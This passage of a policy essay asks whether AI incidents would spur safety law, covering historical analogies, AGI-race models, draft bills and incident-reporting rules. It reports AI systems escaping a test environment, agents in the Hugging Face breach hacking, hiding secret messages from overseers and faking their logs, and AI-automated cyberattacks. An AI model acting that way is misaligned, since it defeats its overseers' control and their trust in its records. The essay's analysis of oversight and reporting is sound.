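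Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests how advocates might use an incident to argue for safety rules. The firm tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. The argument that worked with all of them began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face breach, and then to future catastrophe. The breach was useful as one step in a longer argument, though focus groups are too small to show how the country would react.

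### Conditions for an international agreement

Comparing the international responses to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests that five conditions make an agreement more likely. The table applies them to a severe AI incident.

| Condition | Would a severe AI incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| An existing institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together | No. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA |
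| A clear cause | Sometimes, mainly if a company admits that its model was responsible |
| Harm in several countries | Quite likely for a pandemic or a large cyberattack |
| Governments whose interests are aligned | Doubtful, especially for the United States and China |
| A solution ready to use | Partly. Proposals exist, but governments need ways to check compliance |

The first condition looked more attainable in 2023, when governments were setting up AI safety institutes. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and that the 2025 international summit had "action" in its title instead of "safety".

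A way to verify international agreements may be the most important thing missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines a future in which countries shut down a rogue AI together and recognise it as a warning of worse to come. The American and Chinese governments both want to slow down, but each worries that the other will carry on. They agree to limit the size of new training runs, which they can do only if each can check what the other is doing. Even though the incident has convinced everyone of the danger, the agreement still depends on technical work that somebody has to do beforehand.

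By these conditions, a severe AI incident is more likely to lead to narrow responses to that kind of incident than to a general treaty. But the five conditions overlap and come from only four main cases, so they are a rough guide. After COVID-19, governments adopted a treaty without an agreed cause or aligned interests, though they did so late and left its hardest part unfinished. The Chernobyl conventions may also make agreement look too easy, since they required so little of governments. A limit on training runs would require governments to give up something they think could decide who is more powerful.

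### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Most Americans had been vaguely aware of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and of a long-range missile test that August. Sputnik hurt nobody, but it made the danger easy to grasp, because a rocket that could launch a satellite might also carry a warhead. An American admiral called it "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but this reassured few people.

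On 25 November a Senate subcommittee chaired by Lyndon Johnson began six weeks of hearings on the supposed "missile gap", with 73 expert witnesses, according to NASA's *60 years ago*. During the hearings, the rocket meant to launch the first American satellite exploded in front of the world's press. President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA in July 1958, and the agency opened on 1 October, less than a year after Sputnik.

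The alarm over Sputnik also helped people who already wanted federal aid to education. The Senate had resisted such aid for decades, according to STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*. On the day of the launch, a committee clerk named Stewart McClure wrote to his chairman, suggesting that an education bill might pass if they called it a defence bill. Such a bill passed in 1958. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times its level before Sputnik.

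Sputnik opened a policy window in which prepared proposals were adopted, and NASA still exists. But nearly all of the response was meant to make the United States advance faster. According to DocsTeach, Eisenhower's officials were worried about competition with the Soviet Union in high technology, not about the scientific advance itself.

Five years later, the Cuban Missile Crisis had a different result. In 1963 the two superpowers set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. This was probably because the same danger had frightened both governments in 1962, whereas Sputnik was a Soviet triumph that humiliated the United States. An AI incident could resemble either event. If a model escaped its developer's control and did damage in both America and China, each government would have reason to fear its own systems. If the incident mainly showed one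 country how capable the other's models were, that country would naturally try to catch up.

Some reactions in 2026 resembled the response to Sputnik. Li (2026), of a Chinese security institute, warned in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that the breakthrough could intensify geopolitical competition. In June, the American government imposed export controls as a safety measure, cutting off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that politicians across Europe responded by calling for faster development of European models. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. The Oxford professor Sandra Wachter objected that talk of a race "plays into the hands" of the companies developing the technology.

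### Why a greater danger may not slow a race

A formal model makes the pessimistic case more exact. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people can. Let V be the value of AGI, S the share of it that the loser gets, π the chance that it turns out safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each side, and I the cost of deploying it. The payoffs are:

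- for the first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other: SπV − (1 − π)D

A rival deploys once going first is worth at least as much as going second. A catastrophe costs each side the same amount, D, whoever causes it, so D cancels out of this comparison and the rival deploys when V reaches I / (π(1 − 2S)). Deployment benefits the two sides together only when V reaches (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π. If an incident persuades everyone that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, this joint threshold rises, but the threshold at which a rival deploys stays the same.

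A worse incident could even speed up the race. If each side thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, D no longer cancels out, and the worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason each side has to build AGI first.

Tan treats a warning shot as information about D, the size of a catastrophe. An incident could also lower π by persuading both sides that their systems are less likely to be safe, and under Tan's formula a lower π delays deployment. The table uses invented numbers, with I at 10 and S at zero.

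| What both sides believe | Rivals deploy when V reaches | Deployment is worthwhile for both when V reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of safety, catastrophe costs each side 100 | 11 | 33 |
| Catastrophe costs each side 200 | 11 | 56 |
| Chance of safety is only 60%, catastrophe costs 100 | 17 | 150 |

In the last row, the rivals wait longer but fall even further short of the point at which deployment makes sense for both.

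Tan concludes that a warning shot would work only if it changed the payoffs. Governments could require a deposit that developers forfeit if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate, or could guarantee the loser a share of the gains. Closing the gap entirely would take a deposit of 2D. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still help. The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions has a similar purpose, but developers would pay after the harm rather than before it.

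Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. If the perceived risk of accelerating is greater than the advantage of being first, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* similarly finds that adding existential risk to a model of rivalry could create conditions for cooperation.

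The results differ mainly because Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will not stop. Holding back then gives up the prize without preventing the catastrophe. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both sides can choose restraint, and a danger they both recognise gives them a reason to. Real governments are somewhere in between, and better verification would move them closer to the case where both can choose restraint. Both models represent each country as a single decision-maker, so they cannot show what happens when an incident turns voters against their own country's AI companies.

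### Whether legislation can keep pace

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Anthropic's software to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several attacks. Less than eight months later, on 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig described what it believed was the first fully automated ransomware attacker. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress took seventeen months to pass a law about oil tankers, but tankers changed very little in that time.

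If Congress took as long to pass the SAFE AI Act as it took to pass the oil law, most of the act's rules would take effect nearly three years after the incident that inspired them, counting the act's 18-month delay. Governments can act much faster by order, but orders are easier to withdraw.

A warning also has to come early enough to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the damage may stay small until it is too late to act. If they are right, waiting for a worse incident is dangerous even if governments would respond well to it. Governments could have several chances to legislate if capabilities and damage grow more steadily.

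### What would last

Strong rules adopted after an incident can stop working even if nobody repeals them. Britain's 1894 lifeboat table failed in this way as ships outgrew it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As training methods become more efficient, models below that threshold can match the capabilities of earlier models above it. The European Commission can change the figure without a new law, which makes the rule more likely to stay useful. The 1962 drug law has aged well for a related reason. It set a standard of proof and left the FDA to apply it to later drugs.

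Agencies are probably the most likely safeguards to survive, as the British and American institutes have under new names. A surviving agency keeps expertise in government that a later government can use to write stricter rules, though the agency may no longer be doing its original job.

Security powers could be the longest-lasting safeguards but the least helpful. Governments often keep powers that mostly affect foreigners, and export controls on AI would fit that pattern. Governments impose and reverse particular controls but keep the power to impose new ones. Brookings mentions a licence requirement for selling one of Nvidia's chips to China, which the United States imposed in 2025 and later reversed. However, barring foreigners from a model does nothing to stop it from escaping a test at home.

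Governments that agreed to international limits on AI would have to decide when to relax them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the number of AI incidents would be a poor guide. If the limits worked, there might be few incidents, and governments could wrongly conclude that the limits were unnecessary. Few incidents under restrictions would be only weak evidence that development would be safe without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose. Agreements between rivals can also expire. The New START treaty expired in 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a binding arms control agreement for the first time in over 50 years, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*.

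### One large incident or many small ones

People may get used to small incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was conscious. People dismiss an early alarm based on weak evidence, then keep dismissing it as the evidence improves. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it won't be news when models try a little harder to escape.

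Events in the months before July 2026 partly support them. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists incidents that drew little response from policymakers. The most damaging was an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, in which AI did about three-quarters of the work and the attackers stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had broken out of a test environment and posted on public websites, but the details were deep in a 244-page document.

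The Hugging Face breach then got far more attention than the Mexican attack, though it did much less harm. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and 15 Republican state attorneys general sent separate letters to OpenAI about it, so earlier incidents had evidently not made everyone indifferent. The essay suggests that the breach made a better story and that the AI companies presented it as important. It was also technically new, since OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown software flaw. With so few cases it is hard to separate these explanations, but the amount of harm clearly did not determine the amount of attention.

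Loss of control might never produce a single obvious event. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) expects it to happen "gradually, and then suddenly". Reporting rules that assess each incident separately can miss harm that builds up across many incidents. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, because scientists broadly agree about the problem, yet governments still find it hard to act on something so slow.

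If an incident were very large, such as a severe pandemic, the government would have little time for AI policy, while AI companies could keep working and would probably be helping to develop the vaccine. Smaller incidents leave people time to learn and build, as the American nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. A series of moderate incidents with clear causes and identifiable companies therefore seems more likely to produce lasting safeguards than one catastrophe, if each incident reveals something new.

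### What would count as evidence

Some future observations would favour one view over the others:

- **A disaster breaks the deadlock.** After a lethal incident, a legislature passes binding rules that it had blocked before, and countries where the incident got little attention do not.
- **Companies explain the disaster away.** The main results are more public money for AI and faster release of models for defence, even though investigators agree that the developer was at fault.
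- **People need prior understanding.** The same incident changes policy mainly in places where officials and voters already understood the risk.
- **No disaster is needed.** Governments agree to binding limits during a quiet period, and leaders give their own safety as a reason.

The export controls of June 2026 are a partial example of the last of these, because officials acted before any accident. But they were worried about hacking, and there is no sign that they feared for their own lives.

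Public opinion may offer an earlier test. The fieldwork for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the survey is a good baseline. If later surveys show that support for regulation rose only among people who were already worried about AI, that would support the campaigners who stress prior understanding. A rise among people who had not thought much about AI would better support those who expect a disaster to persuade the public by itself.

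## How to prepare for a window

Advocates can do most of the work on a law before anyone knows when a window will open. They can write the text, estimate its cost, choose an agency to run it, find supporters in both parties and help train the staff. A government can also prepare to find out quickly what an AI system did, because the right remedy depends on what went wrong.

### Drafts, agencies and money

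Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). In late July, soon after the Hugging Face breach became public, they introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill covered transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency power, and it overrode state law more narrowly than the draft, as the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. Because the draft's parts were separable, its sponsors could introduce the one that the news had made urgent.

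Even a rejected bill can be useful later. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which included a kill switch. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revived the kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols, and to a law Newsom had signed that month, which lets the state certify independent organisations to check AI models for safety risks. In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

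International preparation is less advanced. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and countries have no standard protocol for reporting an incident, as *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out. A convention on AI like those that followed Chernobyl would need a rule for when one government must warn the others, and researchers have only recently begun to test possible rules.

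Drafts should also name the agency that will do the work. The June draft gave a role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published a draft that would instead create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and allow tests before a model's public release. The kill-switch bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under another of Moran's bills, companies would report incidents to the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Representative Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The Commerce Department would therefore learn of dangers that the Homeland Security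 Department would have the power to stop. That could work, but somebody would have to arrange beforehand how the two share information.

An agency with new duties and no new money may not achieve much. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the American AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Anthropic had received $4 billion from Amazon alone. When President Biden told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, many gave the title to someone who already had a demanding job. California may repeat this mistake. In August 2026, ten days after a cyberattack forced Suisun City to shut down its network, the state ordered every agency to designate an AI cybersecurity officer, according to CSDA's *New California AI Cyber Defense Program* (2026). A costed proposal would include the number of these posts that are full-time and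 who pays for them.

### Staff and allies

AI companies also want to hire the few people who understand both advanced AI and government. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives detailed advice on carrying out SB 53, the 2025 California law on AI safety frameworks and incident reports. One of its writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is at OpenAI.

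Staff also need practice. The Future Society, a non-profit, works with federal officials, congressional staff and state agencies to test how well existing laws would handle an AI emergency. Its *AI Security Policy* warns that "reporting is not response", because no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. RAND researchers called for emergency protocols a year before the breach, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

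China added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, reports that Chinese guidelines also define severity levels and a four-phase response, and it urges Australia to write its own plan. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) found that China, the EU and some American states were converging on the use of company safety policies. Similar domestic rules might make an international agreement easier to write, but they would not settle how countries check on each other.

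Some people think the supply of proposals already exceeds demand. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that good safety practices exist but nobody enforces them, because most influential policymakers don't believe there is a problem. The essay counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, up from a handful in early 2023. *A key bottleneck for effective AI governance* argues nearly the opposite, that policymakers have no way to steer research towards the solutions they need, so nobody may ever produce them.

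The events of 2026 give each side some support. Better drafting would not have won over Trump or Speaker Johnson in September. But California had the political will to pass a reporting law in 2025, and the law's wording let the best-known AI incident of 2026 go unreported.

### Finding out what an AI system did

It can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, according to the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves American intelligence agencies. The guidebook therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before it is deployed. The plan sets out what to do with the system while investigators look for the cause.

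Investigators also need access. OpenAI let two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face breach, and they published a 91-page analysis five weeks after the disclosure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the starting date as 26 June. Either way, the period left out irregular activity that OpenAI had detected in May. The report revealed a great deal about the agents, but the researchers had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, which a regulator would also want to know.

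Arnold and Llerena list questions that an investigation should answer. How hard was the test environment to escape? What instructions and incentives did the models have, and how did their safeguards differ from those on public models? How long did the company take to notice, and had anything similar happened before? A law could require developers to keep the records needed to answer these questions.

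CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed in 2024 that an independent agency investigate significant AI incidents, much as transport safety boards investigate crashes. The agency would have to exist before the incident, because passing a law and hiring investigators could easily take longer than a company keeps its logs.

### Which incidents companies should report

Incident reporting can show officials what small failures look like before a large one happens. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether reporting rules, as they stood in April 2026, would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They began by designing their own test for when an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria:

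1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do the rules exclude it, as they might exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or did the developer lose control of the model or its weights (the numbers that make it work)? If so, escalate immediately, even if no harm has followed.
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
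5. How severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessor then escalates the incident, issues a milder alert or discards it. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, asking what evidence was available at each point. They then varied the facts to see when the decision changed. They escalated five incidents, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

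A state-sponsored hacking campaign led to immediate escalation. The researchers excluded an alleged ricin plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. They also excluded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI had not caused the shooting, but a government would surely want to know about the missed warning.

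Gomez and colleagues then compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and SB 53. The table shows the gaps they found and how other fields handle similar problems.

| Gap | Example | Practice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Companies usually have to report only after harm occurs | Under SB 53, stolen model weights count only if they lead to death, injury or property damage | Under WHO rules, a country must report a single case of smallpox |
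| The rules assess each incident separately | At its peak, the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and each might rate as moderate harm | EU rules make financial firms combine incidents that share a cause |
| Some thresholds are too vague and others too high | The EU asks about breaches of fundamental-rights law; one SB 53 threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | EU financial rules use measures such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption |
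| The rules cover events but miss continuing harm | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Banks monitor fraud losses and act when they exceed a set tolerance |

The researchers tested their own criteria on the ten incidents but based their criticisms of the two laws on reading the texts. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some incidents differently. Their severity ratings for the deepfake case are also hard to reconcile. They report that grouping the images raised the harm to a severe level, but also that the case did not reach that level in any single category under the scale's own definitions.

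The Hugging Face breach was a better test of SB 53, because it happened after the law was assessed. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably did not fit this category, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing.

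About 700 agents had joined the attack. The outside investigation later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deception. So the law had made the duty to report depend on facts that may emerge only after a report. Under Gomez and colleagues' third criterion, the loss of control alone would probably have been enough. But they issued only an alert for an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer, so even that criterion needs a clearer definition.

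Gailmard and colleagues fear that broad or ambiguous reporting duties would discourage participation or fill the system with poor data. They would require reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary. Arnold and Llerena favour requiring brief reports on a wide range of incidents and more detailed reports on fewer. Their approach seems better suited to AI, because a serious incident has already fallen outside a narrow definition and a brief notice takes a large developer very little effort.

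In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warns that incident reports could expose companies to lawsuits, which would make a reporting law hard to pass. A representative of the Future Society replies that a company could show in court that it took reasonable care by pointing out that it took part and learned from other companies' incidents. Both could be right, since a report may help one company in court and hurt another.

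No reporting rule for developers will catch everything. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena warn that a law that ties reporting to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

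### Preparing or pushing now: an illustration

Suppose a group can spend its budget either on preparing for a window or on lobbying for the same policy today. All the numbers here are invented. There is a 50 per cent chance that a window opens. If it does, preparation raises the chance of adoption from 10 to 25 per cent, and adoption makes 20 years of difference, in the sense used in the decay model. The expected gain is:

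0.5 × (0.25 − 0.10) × 20 = 1.5 policy-years

Lobbying now raises the chance of adoption from 2 to 5 per cent:

(0.05 − 0.02) × 20 = 0.6 policy-years

Preparation is worth two and a half times as much, but a change in one assumption can reverse this.

| Assumption | Prepare | Push now |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Only a 10% chance of a window | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A 70% chance that irreversible harm comes before the window | 0.45 | 0.6 |
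| Preparation also makes a bad measure 10 points more likely in the window | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Pushing now is better if the chance of a window is below 20 per cent. It is also better if there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the harm comes first, assuming that a policy adopted now would prevent it. The 60 per cent figure leaves out the value of preventing that harm, so the true break-even point is lower. The row on harm coming first matters most to people who expect no recovery from the first serious loss of control.

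The last row assumes that the bad measure also makes 20 years of difference and does as much harm each year as the good one does good. For example, a group might draft an emergency power to halt dangerous models, and legislators might pass it without the group's safeguards. A president could then use it to punish companies he dislikes. Preparation loses its advantage once it makes such an outcome nine percentage points more likely.

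The effect of preparation is the least certain number, because nobody has counted how many prepared proposals fail. If preparation raised the chance of adoption by less than six percentage points instead of fifteen, pushing now would be better even with a 50 per cent chance of a window.

The two strategies also overlap, because a bill that fails now can be used later. SB 1047 failed in 2024, but officials could return to it two years later. If a failed push today made adoption in a later window about nine percentage points more likely, it would be worth as much as preparation. This favours introducing a serious bill before it can pass, as long as its defeat doesn't turn potential allies against it.

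### What to make permanent and what to review

*Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait leave people exposed. It also warns that California's early choices about which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports will affect how the state manages AI risk for years. A law written in the weeks after an incident is especially likely to contain mistakes, so its drafters should decide which parts will be hard to change.

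The parts of a law that produce information are the best ones to make permanent. Reporting duties, whistleblower protections and investigators' access to records are useful whether AI turns out to be more or less dangerous than people expect. Stable funding for the agency is also worth making permanent, since a legislature can leave a law in force but cut the money to enforce it. Permanence could entrench a poor agency, which is a reason to specify its basic functions in the statute and leave its methods open.

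Restrictions on particular models, powers to halt a system and any override of state law are better candidates for a review date. Their value depends on facts that may change within a year, and a government could misuse these measures. Drafters also need to decide whether a measure should expire if the legislature does nothing, as it would under a sunset clause. Expiry is a sensible default for an emergency order against one company, but it may be safer to keep a basic safety standard in force until a replacement is ready.

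Technical thresholds need a faster way to change. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer falls under the rules if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts as a "large" developer, with more duties, if it also has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. These figures are easy to check, but they can become outdated, like the EU's threshold. Moran's reporting bill would have the Commerce Department designate models by capability. Capability is closer to what matters, but it is harder to measure and easier for a company to dispute.

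SB 53 directs California's technology department to recommend updates every year, but legislators still have to adopt them (Governor of California, 2025). In August 2026, after a hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026). Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency limited authority to revise reporting rules itself.

As a workable compromise, the statute could state its purpose and set an initial threshold, and the agency could reconsider that threshold every year and publish its reasons. The statute could also require the legislature to approve any large relaxation, so that an agency under pressure couldn't quietly exempt everyone. This would create a small ratchet, because rules would be easier to tighten than to loosen, so it should apply only to duties that are easy to meet, such as reporting.

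### Should advocates use crises?

Some campaigners expect more incidents and advise advocates not only to prepare for them but also to amplify the ones that best support the policies they want. In their view, policy changes when people feel a problem strongly enough to accept the drawbacks of a solution. Most people could regard the Hugging Face breach as one AI company's trouble with another, whereas an attack on a hospital or an airport would have produced much stronger demands for action.

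There is a case for choosing which incidents to publicize and when. Companies will present incidents to suit themselves, and nobody can give every incident equal attention. Senator Kefauver's leak about thalidomide was selective and timed to help his bill, but the story was true and the public had good reason to hear it.

However, advocates who choose incidents by how well they fit a policy give the public a biased sample. The continuing psychological harms that Gomez and colleagues describe would get little attention, because there is no single event to amplify. The policy may also not fit the incident. The breach revived interest in kill switches, but Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that OpenAI seemed to have continued business as usual despite earlier red flags. If so, the company mainly failed to act on a warning, which a better kill switch would not have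 fixed. Compulsory outside audits might have helped more.

One safeguard is to publish a proposal in advance and state which incidents it should prevent. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, now says the bill would have covered the breach. He may be wrong, but anyone can check his claim against the bill's 2024 text.

Advocates who exaggerate can also lose the trust they will need in the next window. Someone who declared in July that OpenAI's agents had deceived the company would have been right, but only by luck, and someone who keeps making claims that way will eventually raise a false alarm. People who warned about AI risk have already spent years answering the charge that it was science fiction, and a few false alarms would make that charge easier to repeat.

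It is harder to judge whether the public has consented to a plan prepared in advance. Klein's objection to plans kept private until a crisis applies to safety rules too. Yet the public does not always get a fairer say when there is no crisis. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and eight members of Congress told Newsom that the risks it addressed were hypothetical. Publishing a draft before a crisis, then holding a vote on the most intrusive powers once the alarm has faded, would answer much of Klein's objection.

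Advocates may also come to want disasters. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that some AI security experts had thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act. People who predict such an accident could easily become disappointed when one turns out to be minor. A group whose plan works only after a disaster may also neglect prevention. The 1.5 policy-years in the illustration do not account for people hurt in the event that opens the window, so they are no reason to make that event more likely. Withholding a warning or a fix because an incident would help the cause would be indefensible, and would probably destroy the cause if it became known.

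Groups can reduce the temptation by preparing for windows that need no disaster, such as the new Congress in January 2027. They can also collect evidence from near misses, which can give officials grounds for a new rule before anyone dies. International aviation rules require countries to investigate near misses without assigning blame. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary federal hub for AI incidents, modelled partly on the confidential system American pilots use to report safety problems.
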